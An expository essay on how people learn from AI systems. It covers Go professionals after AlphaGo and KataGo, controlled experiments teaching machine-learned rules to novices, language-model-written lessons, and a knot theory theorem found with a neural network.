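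Nobody recorded which professionals used the programs or how much, so Choi and colleagues used age as a rough substitute. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the programs became available. Older players used the programs too, so this difference probably understates the full effect. Less skilled professionals also gained slightly more. The bottom fifth improved by up to 49% and the top tenth by up to 45%.

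### When the improvement began

The three studies put the turning point at different dates.

| Study | Moves in the main tests | Scored by | Improvement dated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues (2021) | First 50 by each player | Leela Zero | October 2017 |
| Shin and colleagues (2023) | First 60 of each game | KataGo | 2016 to 2017 |
| Choi and colleagues (2025) | First 30 of each game | Leela Zero | February 2017 |

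Choi and colleagues start from February 2017, when an update gave an earlier program, Leela, the kind of deep learning AlphaGo used. They consider the updated Leela the first publicly available program to surpass the best human players. The dates conflict less than they appear to, because the improvement was gradual. In their fitted trend, the gain was only about 0.22 points in the first full quarter after Leela's update and grew by about 0.12 points each quarter. It would have been roughly 0.35 points when Leela Zero arrived in October 2017, compared with as much as 1.3 points later, so most of the improvement came after that month on either account.

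Shin, Kim and Kim's "moves only" period runs from March 2016 to October 2017. Leela's update did not exist for the first 11 of those 19 months, so averaging over the whole period would dilute a small gain near its end. The 2023 study treats 2016 and 2017 as a single transition, without separating the events within it.

The argument about explanation depends on exactly when players began to improve. If it was in the spring of 2017, the cause may have been Leela's analysis or the 50 games that DeepMind published in May, which contained only moves. Fitting a straight line to quarterly averages is not enough to distinguish these causes.

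### Analysis or just more examples

Leela Zero differed from AlphaGo in more than its display. Professionals could use it to analyze thousands of positions of their choice, including ones from a game they had lost the day before. With AlphaGo, they could study only the positions it happened to reach in a small number of games. Players may have improved because they saw many more good moves, because those moves applied to positions from their own games, because they could follow the continuations, or because they had had another year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

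Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, told a Korean newspaper in 2019 that he looks at the program's suggestions, reviews other positions and uses it to predict opponents' early moves. In a later interview, which Choi and colleagues also quote, he said the programs had made the old group reviews "almost meaningless". A player can now find a mistake by looking for a move where the winning probability drops, for example from 60% to 40%. To understand how to avoid the next mistake, though, the player probably also needs to study the sequence of moves that would follow.

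Some anecdotal evidence suggests that players can learn from moves alone. Fan Hui, who lost five games to AlphaGo in 2015, said the matches made him see Go completely differently. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* repeats a report that his world ranking then soared, but the rise could have had other causes.

A fairer test would show some players only a program's moves in their own games, show others the same moves with probabilities and continuations, and compare how both play afterward. The historical records can't replace this test because nearly everyone saw the moves and the analysis in the same order. Displayed analysis seems likely to help, for the reason given in the example of the threatened group, but the Go data don't show that players needed it.

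### Memorized or understood

Professionals may not consult programs during a match, so whatever produces their better moves must be in their heads, which makes this a clear case of reuse. Cheating is unlikely to explain the results, because the best-known case, in which a 13-year-old professional used a program in an online match, dates from September 2020, after the periods studied by Choi and colleagues and by Shin, Kim and Kim.

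Players could still be reciting memorized moves, since openings recur and all three studies find the improvement mainly there. In the figures from Choi and colleagues, the younger players' extra gain averages 0.203 points a move over the first 30 moves of a game but only 0.050 over the first 180. This implies an average of about 0.02 points a move over moves 31 to 180, about a tenth of the gain in the opening.

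Compared with older players, younger ones became 3.1 percentage points more likely to play Leela Zero's first choice but only 2.5 points more likely to play one of its top three, so their use of its second and third choices must have fallen slightly relative to the older group's. Choi and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that players learned from the program, which seems right, but copying would also produce it.

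The 2023 study takes this possibility seriously and tests it in several ways:

- About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice. With those removed, the remaining moves still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained. Quality nevertheless rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players also responded better right after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would have run out.

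These results make it unlikely that players only memorized whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against players having memorized smaller pieces. A player can reproduce a studied corner sequence at move 25 of a game nobody has played before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be memorized, since it may be KataGo's second choice or Leela Zero's first. Players who use a program to study likely opponents' mistakes can memorize the replies to those too.

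Choosing which remembered pattern suits a new board takes judgement, so the evidence favors something more flexible than recitation. But even top players do not understand all of the programs' moves, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in the forum post *Article* (towforce, 2026). One top player, Kim, says the program seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension".

Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, in an account of players replicating what programs suggest, reports that Shin Jin-seo matches the programs' choices over 37% of the time. That rate doesn't by itself show copying, because good players agree with a strong program on many moves without having copied it. In the 2023 study, professionals since 1950 averaged 40%, and most of their games came before AlphaGo. The study's figure covers only openings and Shin's may not, so the two aren't strictly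 comparable.

### New moves

In their 2023 study, Shin and colleagues propose that players improved partly by becoming more willing to try something new. For each game, they found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game, then subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that departs from precedent earlier scores higher. If the first nine moves matched an earlier game but the tenth had never followed them, the game scores 60 − 10 = 50 for novelty. Novelty rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, even when the researchers added 600,000 moves from KataGo's own games to the earlier record so that openings borrowed from a program would not count as new.

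Novel moves also became better. They were about 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage of a game before the strong programs, and about 0.09 points worse afterward. Scientific American reported that novel moves now contributed more than known moves to the quality of play, but the figures show only that they improved more than known moves did.

Novel moves must have had a tiny direct effect on the average. By this definition, each game has only one, and the study scored up to 60 moves per game. The novel move's extra improvement of 0.515 points, spread over 60 moves, accounts for less than 0.01 points of the overall gain of about 0.6. Novelty could still have mattered indirectly, if players who abandoned old habits early went on to think more carefully about later moves. The researchers say only that novelty may have played a part.

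### Grading by the teacher

The studies graded players using the same kind of program the players had learned from. In two of the studies, that program was Leela Zero, which the Korean national team had used for training. A player who picked up the program's arbitrary preferences would score better without becoming stronger. AlphaZero had such preferences in chess, where different training runs settled on different replies in the same opening.

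The 2023 study reduces this problem by using KataGo, but KataGo was trained in much the same way as Leela Zero and may favor the same moves. Shin, Kim and Kim also checked their measure against results and found that winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88. This somewhat supports the measure, though part of the difference is automatic, since a losing player must at some point have made moves that lowered the program's estimate.

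When humans play each other, every win is somebody else's loss, so results can show whether one group gained on another but not whether everyone became stronger. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Some of that increase would have happened anyway as teenagers matured. After adjusting for rankings and other factors, Choi and colleagues put the gain at 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves statistically account for about 19% of it. So the improvement in opening moves that the program measured seems to help players win, but modestly.

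Games against a program are a more independent check. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, starting with two stones on the board. He lost the first badly. In the second, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose a long standard corner sequence, the "flying dagger", to fill part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by four and a half points. He won the third by eleven and a half, as 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

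Few people would have expected this. Lantz's *go lives* quotes a participant who estimates that another leading program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. At that rate, a professional would win at least two games out of three about 3% of the time. But those games allow a minute a move, while Shin had five hours for each game, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The handicap is worth about 17 points, so KataGo is still much stronger on equal terms. Without a similar match by a champion who never trained with programs, it is unclear how much of the result is due to what Shin learned from them and how much to his talent.

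### Better patterns and fewer of them

As players learned from the same few programs, their openings became more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi and colleagues tracked the use of standard corner patterns, called *joseki*, in professional games from 2003 through 2021. Joseki are sequences that both sides accept as a fair exchange, and professionals had refined them over centuries. The study defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

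The corner patterns that had dominated before 2017 quickly fell out of use. The most popular new one had almost never appeared before, and at its peak it made up 18.7% of all patterns played. By the programs' estimates, the new patterns are also better balanced, so neither player gains an advantage in the corner. This seems to add to what people know about Go, since no one could previously measure whether an exchange was fair.

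The four most common patterns together had accounted for 8 to 13% of play for about 15 years. Their share rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index H for Go rose from about 0.005, the value for 200 equally common patterns, to about 0.05, the value for 20. By this measure, professionals' repertoire became about a tenth as varied.

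Games can become more alike even as novelty rises. The 2023 study compares whole-board positions with those from earlier games, while the pattern study compares corner patterns played in the same year. If all players replace the old patterns with the same few new ones, their games differ from past games sooner and resemble each other more.

The best players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that a program that gives no explanations is most useful to people who can work them out. This is plausible and fits the idea that a learner has to be close enough to the teacher's level. But top players may also have converged more because they have more time to prepare and more to lose from an inferior opening. Their greater convergence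 is consistent with the finding that weaker professionals improved slightly more, because adopting a pattern is different from playing better moves, and weaker players had more mistakes to remove.

Players also spend less time on these patterns during games than they used to, and more on the later stages, when they can no longer rely on preparation. This makes sense if the new patterns are better, but Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, thinks something is lost. "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he said, in a passage from MIT Technology Review that chetday and towforce (2026) discuss in *Article*.

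### When the teacher is wrong

A more practical objection to relying on one answer key is that some of its answers may be wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. They steer the game toward positions that KataGo misjudges, though they do not play Go well in general. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that one such strategy beat KataGo in 97% of games. People can also learn to exploit such weaknesses, as Kellin Pelrine did.

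KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practiced against it and used it to analyze their games. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had exploited these blind spots before. This is some evidence that professionals had not come to understand the program's play, if understanding includes predicting when it will fail. But the positions seldom arise between two people trying to play well, so a professional preparing for a human opponent had little reason to look for them.

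The blind spots probably don't invalidate the measured improvement, because in ordinary openings KataGo's judgement is much better than any human's. But the Human-AI Gap would not reveal an error that players had learned from a program, and would count those who adopted it as having improved. Rivals might expose the error by winning with other moves, as they did with bad patterns in the past, but this is less likely when most of them prepare with the same program and play the same few openings.

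## Experiments that teach machine-learned rules to novices

No comparison group of Go professionals studied the same positions without programs, so nobody can say how much the programs' analysis helped those who used it. Experimenters can create such a comparison by teaching a machine's rule to some people and giving others only the examples the machine learned it from. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, made this comparison part of his 1988 definition of ultra-strong machine learning, as Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*.

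Michie graded learning programs as weak, strong or ultra-strong. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a written rule. An ultra-strong learner also teaches its rule to people, who then do better than people who studied the same examples without the rule. AlphaZero is a weak learner on this scale, however well it plays, because its knowledge stays in its weights.

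The ultra-strong grade requires a comparison group because people learn from examples anyway. Suppose learners score 3 out of 10 on a test, study some examples along with a machine's rule, and then score 6. If similar learners who saw only the examples also reach 6, the rule added nothing. If they reach 8, the rule got in the way. (The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles had no comparison group.) Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, write the effect of an explanation as

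E = C(with the explanation) − C(examples alone)

where each C is a group's average accuracy on new cases. In the last example E is 6 − 8 = −2 points, so the explanation did harm.

### Learning a rule from a family tree

Most of these experiments use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules a person can read. The program receives background facts, examples where a relation holds (positive examples) and examples where it does not (negative examples). It then looks for rules that cover every positive example and no negative one.

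Take a family in which Jake and Matilda are Alice's parents, Alice is Ted's mother, John is Harry's father and Harry is Sam's father. An unknown relation p holds for (Jake, Ted), (Matilda, Ted) and (John, Sam), but not for (Jake, Alice). The program might first try "A is the father of B's father". This covers John and Sam but misses the pairs linked through Alice. "A is an ancestor of B" covers all three pairs, but also the negative example. These rules fit:

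- p(A, B) if q(A, C) and q(C, B)
- q(A, B) if father(A, B)
- q(A, B) if mother(A, B)

To check whether p(Jake, Ted) is true, one looks for a C that makes both q(Jake, C) and q(C, Ted) true, and Alice does. People would call p "grandparent" and q "parent", but the program doesn't need those words. Some programs can invent q themselves, which makes definitions shorter. Without q, defining p takes four rules, one for each combination of father and mother, and defining great-grandparent takes eight.

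### Students who could apply a rule but not find it

Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as made-up chemistry. They replaced the family names with two-letter strings and asked 43 cognitive science undergraduates to work out when a relation called "exothermic" held. A program named Metagol had learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples and written them in the programming language Prolog. The students had a good background in logic and Prolog.

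The first group of 22 students studied the examples, tried to write the rule and took a seven-question test. They then read Metagol's rules and took an equivalent test. The second group of 21 did an unrelated task, read the rules and took the test once. Only one student in the first group found the right rule unaided, and Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the scores. The other 21 in that group averaged 1.76 out of 7 after studying the examples and 5.24 after reading the rules. The second group, which had not studied the examples, averaged 4.33.

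Comparing 4.33 with 1.76 is the best test of Michie's criterion, because these scores come from different people taking their first test. The published standard deviations give this 2.57-point gap a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 4.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, some of the gap may reflect reluctance to guess. Five of the seven questions asked only whether the relation held for a given pair, so blind guessing would average 2.5 on those alone. Students who scored below that presumably answered "don't know" to several questions, as some did in a companion experiment.

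Students who read the rules could reuse them without necessarily understanding them. In the companion experiment, 78 students worked with several sets of family rules. For the grandfather rules, the 46 students who misnamed the relation still averaged 5.15 out of 7, compared with 6.68 for the 28 who named it correctly. A student can evidently work through a rule line by line without recognizing what it describes.

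The machine-learned rule also contained nothing new to people. Every student knew what a grandparent was, but the disguise kept them from using that knowledge. Muggleton and colleagues established that some rules are hard for people to find in examples but easy to apply once somebody states them.

### When explanations do harm

In a 2020 study, Ai and colleagues turned from classifying pairs to choosing moves in a game. They began with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) and ran three trials, with London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers. None showed a consistent effect. Ai and colleagues thought that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the explanations had overwhelmed the children.

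They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. Each territory holds one or more resources, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Few people notice that the winning combinations match the lines in noughts and crosses.

Ai and colleagues selected 58 people with first scores near the average from 90 online workers and split them at random into two groups of 29. Everyone tried 15 positions, practiced on nine more with the correct answers shown, and then faced rotated and flipped versions of the original 15. During practice, one group also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules a program had learned. The rules use the term "pair" for two parts of a winning combination with the third part still free.

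| Position | Learned rule, in words | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Make the move that wins | None visible |
| Win in two | Make two pairs while the opponent has none | Better than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | Make one pair, let the opponent block it, then make two pairs | Scores fell after the lesson (p = 0.005) |

The evidence of harm is statistically a little stronger than the evidence of benefit. With three kinds of position to test, a cautious analyst would want a p-value below about 0.017, and only the result showing harm meets that threshold. But that p-value is for the taught group's drop from its own earlier score, not for a direct comparison with self-study. The benefit appeared only after three trials of the ordinary game had shown none.

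Few learners could put the winning idea into words. Ai and colleagues asked a separate group of 30 online workers to describe the strategy behind some of their moves. For wins in two moves, the researchers rated as good 2 of the 37 descriptions from workers who had seen the explanations, and 1 of the 33 from workers who had not.

### Short enough to hold, and worth the effort

Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only inside a "cognitive window" with two limits.

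The first limit concerns the rule's length. They picture a learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be true. With four templates for building a rule, two basic ideas to put into them (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per line, the number of possible rules with *n* lines is

4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 32ⁿ

That makes 1,024 possibilities for two lines, about a million for four and about 34 billion for seven. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two lines for the online workers and four for a small group of university students, based on what people wrote about their strategies. The rule for winning in three moves has seven lines. They predict that a rule beyond the limit does harm, because people learn part of it and apply that part wrongly.

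The second limit is that using the rule must take less effort than solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. Ai and colleagues estimate effort by adding up the symbols a person would have to handle while working through the rule. A board, for example, counts as 10, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. "Make the move that wins" saves no effort, because players do that anyway. Counting pairs does, because a player with two pairs doesn't have to imagine each of the opponent's replies.

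Both conditions are sensible, but the evidence for the exact limits is weak. Ai and colleagues estimated the first limit from the same results it is meant to explain. The experiment also used only three kinds of position, and the rules got longer as the positions got harder, so difficulty alone might account for the fall in scores.

If a rule is too long to learn at once, a teacher can split it into parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a method computers use to put items in order. Merge sort uses a simpler skill, merging two ordered rows into one by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. People with no programming background learned to order fruit by weight with a balance scale. Those who learned merging before sorting did better than those who learned sorting first, and explanations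 of merging also helped them sort later. Some worked out on their own how to divide the fruit into small groups, order each group and merge the results.

Other experiments with compact advice fit the same pattern. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), players managed a virtual kitchen better after reading short tips generated by an algorithm. In *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020), people given a machine-made flowchart for a planning task reached a median of 66.5% of the best possible score, compared with 42.9% for people without it. Only about a quarter of those given the flowchart followed its strategy in more than 80% of their choices, which means many benefited without fully adopting it.

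### Learning by watching a machine

A short idea may not need an explanation. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people collect points by making ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept losses early in order to reach links worth 400 points each. People dislike losses, so they seldom find this strategy, but a learning program found it after a few minutes of training.

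The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves, with no written explanation. They then solved new networks themselves.

In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, when nobody had watched a machine for three generations. In each generation descended from machines, about 30% to 50% of players described the strategy in their own words. People who had learned it could apply it to new problems without the machine.

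The advantage shrank from about 405 points in the first generation taught by machines to about 229 in the last, and six populations lost the strategy. The comparison also differs from Michie's because it is between people who could learn from machines and people who could learn only from other people. It therefore does not show whether a written rule would have worked better than watching.

### Language models write the lessons

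In the Island Game and merge sort studies, experts had to translate the learned rules into ordinary language by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models for this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The resulting lessons taught a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible.

Each circuit had one faulty gate, which kept a light bulb from turning on. A tester could add power at some point in the circuit. If the bulb lit up, the fault lay before that point, and if it stayed dark, the fault lay elsewhere. The best test splits the suspects into equal groups. If a fraction *p* of the suspects falls into one group, the information that a test is expected to provide is

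H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, a split of two and six yields 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven yields 0.54 bits. Participants chose the first test for each problem and received a score based on how much information it yielded.

An inductive logic program learned the strategy. Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, translated its rules into plain English. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turned the translations into lessons, then graded the lessons alongside OpenAI's o3-mini. Ai and colleagues checked the highest-graded lessons for errors and chose the final ones from among them. All five models came out between early 2024 and February 2025, so the newest is nearly two years old.

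The analysis covered 144 participants in three groups. Forty studied on their own with feedback, 62 also read the generated lessons, and 42 read short lessons by experts instead. Everyone then answered five questions about circuits and five in each of two related domains: finding a clog in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The same halving strategy works for both.

The groups did not differ significantly in any domain (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed an advantage of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the 2018 chemistry experiment, where the gap between the rule group and the examples-only group was about 1.15 standard deviations.

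Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 participants who had done best on their first trial. Among them, the experts' lessons on circuits beat self-study by 1.08 standard deviations and beat the generated lessons by 0.97. The generated lessons were no better than self-study. This is suggestive at best, because Ai and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and one trial is a poor measure of ability. That trial also seems to have come after the lessons, so they could have influenced who counted as a strong learner. In the other two domains, the experts' advantage appeared only when participants were divided further, among careful readers for lists and among quick readers on the harder problems for pipes.

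### Why the generated lessons fell short

Ai and colleagues blame the length of the generated lessons. In fewer than 40 words, the experts told people to choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The generated version takes more than 300 words and introduces four named tools, including a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". Readers have to learn these names before they reach the main idea, which can be explained without them.

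The language models' grades did not reveal the problem. The models graded the generated style of explanation above the handwritten ones that had taught people the Island Game and merge sort. They also gave grades of 8, 6 and 9 to an explanation with a basic error about how a test divides a circuit. Developers who select explanations by such grades may end up with lessons that language models rate highly but that teach people nothing.

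One of the chosen lessons may also have been wrong, although Ai and colleagues had judged it a correct account of the strategy. Under this lesson, readers divide the gates by looking for those that rely solely on the test point for power. Under the experts' method, they look for gates whose every outgoing cable leads to the test point. Both methods produce the same division in a single line of gates. But suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which needs power from both and feeds the bulb. A tester adds power to the cable leaving gate 1. This separates gate 1 from the other two, because the bulb lights if gate 1 is faulty and stays dark if the fault is in gate 2 or gate 3. The generated lesson, read literally, puts all three gates in the same group, because none of them relies solely on that cable for power.

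There may also have been little left to teach. Before the test, everyone saw a worked example that pointed out two good tests and explained why each leaves only two suspects. People who understood it already knew most of the strategy, so a lesson could not save them much work. This would fit the second limit of the cognitive window.

### From novices to scientists

These experiments isolate the effect of teaching better than the chess and Go studies do, because the experimenters assigned people to groups and knew what each group had seen. But their tasks were less realistic. A family relation, a nine-square game and a small circuit each have a complete solution that fits in a few lines, and the experimenters knew it in advance. A novice also has more to gain from one good rule than an expert does. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a short rule exists for what a large network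 has learned about proteins, or whether a biologist could use it.

King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, nevertheless wants to apply Michie's highest grade to science. King helped develop Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. King uses "AI scientist" to mean a system that proposes, tests and revises hypotheses, and argues that the strongest test of an AI scientist's explanations is whether human scientists taught by it can solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they could not before. King asks for a controlled study of human performance as evidence, because a language model can produce a persuasive account that has little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

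The proposal rightly uses the teaching test to measure what people gained. King judges correctness separately, by experiment, observation or proof, so a discovery that nobody can learn from could still count as true. King also requires explanations to be faithful, but a teaching test does not establish this. A made-up account of how a system reached its result might still contain a rule that helps scientists make better predictions. That would be a serious gap for an overseer who wants to know how the system reasons.

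Such a test would be harder to run with scientists than with students. The comparison group would need the same data and as much time, but no access to the explanation, and withholding it becomes difficult once somebody publishes the discovery. If the benefit were as large as in the 2018 chemistry experiment, about a dozen scientists in each group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation would require about 63 in each group, and a small specialty may not have that many people available.

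## A knot theory theorem found by examining a neural network

In 2021 a team from DeepMind and two universities used a neural network to find a mathematical relation that nobody had known, and then proved a version of it. In the experiments that taught novices about family trees and faulty circuits, by contrast, the experimenters knew the rules in advance. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, and a companion paper by two DeepMind researchers and the Oxford topologists András Juhász and Marc Lackenby gives the proof.

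### Two ways to measure a knot

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a knotted string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if a person could turn one into the other without cutting the string. Topologists tell knots apart by computing invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends or stretches.

One of these, the signature σ, comes from algebra. Topologists take a surface whose edge is the knot and use a square table of numbers, called a matrix, to record how loops on the surface wind around each other. They then add the matrix to its reflection across the diagonal. The resulting matrix has characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and the signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. For a knot, the signature is always even.

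Hyperbolic invariants describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, which is a kind of curved geometry, so its volume is an invariant. Close to the knot, the space narrows into an endless tube called the cusp. The surface of the cusp is a flat torus (the shape of a doughnut's surface), and cutting it open gives a parallelogram. One side, the longitude, runs along the knot and has length λ. The other, the meridian, circles the strand once. If the longitude is drawn horizontally, the meridian is a slanted arrow, which topologists write as a complex number μ with a horizontal part Re(μ) and a vertical part Im(μ).

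These two kinds of invariant come from different branches of mathematics. According to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), some topologists were surprised that any such connection existed.

### From a guess to three numbers

The team first guessed that hyperbolic invariants might predict algebraic ones. They chose the signature as the target because it is a whole number and easy to calculate, even for large knots. Since nobody needed a network to compute signatures, the network's predictions mattered only as evidence that a knot's geometry contains information about its signature.

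Software calculated the invariants of about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million larger, random ones. The team trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. The network was right for 78% of knots outside its training data, compared with 25% for chance. Its wrong answers were all off by exactly 2, the smallest possible error because signatures are always even.

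To find out which measurements the network relied on, the team used gradient-based attribution. This measures how much the network's error L changes when one input xᵢ changes slightly. The score of an input is

rᵢ = the average of |∂L/∂xᵢ| over all the knots

Suppose that for one knot, raising the volume by 0.01 changes L by 0.0001, while raising Re(μ) by 0.01 changes L by 0.005. The slopes are 0.01 and 0.5, so the network is 50 times as sensitive to Re(μ) as to the volume.

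The inputs λ, Re(μ) and Im(μ) stood out. A second network trained on only these three was about as accurate as the first. This retraining is better evidence of their importance than the attribution scores, whose order seems to depend on the method. *KAN* (2024) repeats the task with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. It picks out the same three inputs but finds that the signature depends mostly on Re(μ), whereas the original attribution ranked Im(μ) first. Used alone, Re(μ) gave 65.0% accuracy and Im(μ) gave 43.8%.

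### The natural slope

The mathematicians worked out how to combine the three numbers. They defined a new invariant of a knot K, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / (Re(μ)² + Im(μ)²)

Geometrically, the slope describes a straight path on the torus that leaves the meridian at right angles. The path follows the knot around and returns to the meridian, usually at a different point. By then it has covered one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope. The slope is zero when the parallelogram is a rectangle.

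Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | 2σ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0 | 1.83 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −16 | 2.61 |

When the team plotted signature against slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the slope about twice the signature. A linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, as often as the original network, so people could now replace the network with a one-line formula without losing accuracy. *KAN* reports finding formulas automatically, but they are less convenient. The most accurate one nests sines, tangents and exponentials, and it gets 84.0%, against 83.1% for the natural slope in the same comparison.

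### A false conjecture and a true theorem

The first conjecture was that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

The conjecture held across several large datasets. The team then generated about 36,000 knots by closing up braids, looking for counterexamples, and found some.

The companion paper explains why it fails. If three strands of a suitable knot run in the same direction, giving them q full twists changes the slope by about −9q but 2σ by only about −8q, so the gap grows roughly as q. But the volume stays below a fixed limit, so enough twists will break the inequality whatever c₁ and c₂ are.

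The plots had suggested another false conjecture, that when the signature is large relative to the square root of the volume, it has the same sign as Re(μ). Davies and colleagues constructed counterexamples by twisting two groups of strands in opposite directions, which produced knots with a slope near 4q and a signature near −2q. Random sampling would rarely produce such a knot. A network's accuracy and the patterns people see in plots are evidence only about knots like those in the data.

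The corrected theorem is that there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here inj(K) is the injectivity radius, which measures how thin the space gets outside the cusp. Heavy twisting makes it small, which allows a larger gap. The same c has to work for all hyperbolic knots, since the theorem would be nearly trivial if each knot could have its own. The theorem doesn't give a value for c, so on its own it doesn't give a numerical bound on the gap for a particular knot. In the examples the team calculated, c had to be at least 0.234, and they conjecture that 0.3 is enough.

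The proof starts from a 1978 theorem by Gordon and Litherland, which gives the signature in terms of any surface that has the knot as its edge:

σ(K) = σ(G) + n/2

G is a matrix that describes the surface, σ(G) is the number of positive eigenvalues of G minus the number of negative ones, and n measures how the surface's edge winds around the knot. Davies and colleagues construct a surface for which n is the even number closest to slope(K), so n/2 is close to half the slope. The remaining term, σ(G), cannot be larger than the number of rows in G. They bound that number by cutting the space around the knot into tetrahedra and showing that they need at most a constant times vol(K)/inj(K)³ tetrahedra.

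The proof does not refer to the network or its data, so a topologist can check it without knowing about either. The theorem holds even for knots whose signature the network would get wrong. The proof also shows why the slope is related to the signature and where the approximation may be poor, which readers could not learn from the 78% accuracy. In patent terms, the slope is a general quality that readers can calculate for a new knot before they know its signature, and the theorem covers the full scope.

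Topologists can apply the theorem to questions the network was not trained on. In Dehn surgery, for example, they remove a tube around a knot and glue it back in differently, which usually gives another hyperbolic space. The companion paper lists exceptions for one well-known knot at 16, 17, 18, 18.5, 19 and 20. For this knot, −2σ is 16 and minus the slope is about 18.2. The theorem explains why exceptions should fall near these values, a pattern nobody seems to have noticed before.

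### How much the network contributed

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, breaks the knot project into 11 steps and finds that only two used machine learning. The network provided evidence that a relation existed and helped identify the three inputs that mattered. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, corrected the conjecture and proved the theorem. Lackenby describes machine learning in his lecture slides as essentially "non-linear regression" that can compute predictions but gives no explicit formula.

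Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that conventional statistics would probably have been enough for a problem with a dozen inputs and millions of examples. Later results support this. The network in *KAN* reached 81.6% accuracy with about 200 parameters, compared with about 300,000 in the original network, and a lab at Georgia Tech then reached 80% with an ordinary network of 60 parameters. There are also only 220 ways to choose three inputs from twelve, so a computer could have tried a simple model on each combination. The companion paper reports that the initial scatter plots showed a strong correlation between the signature and Re(μ), although Davies and colleagues elsewhere in the paper credit machine learning with revealing this relationship.

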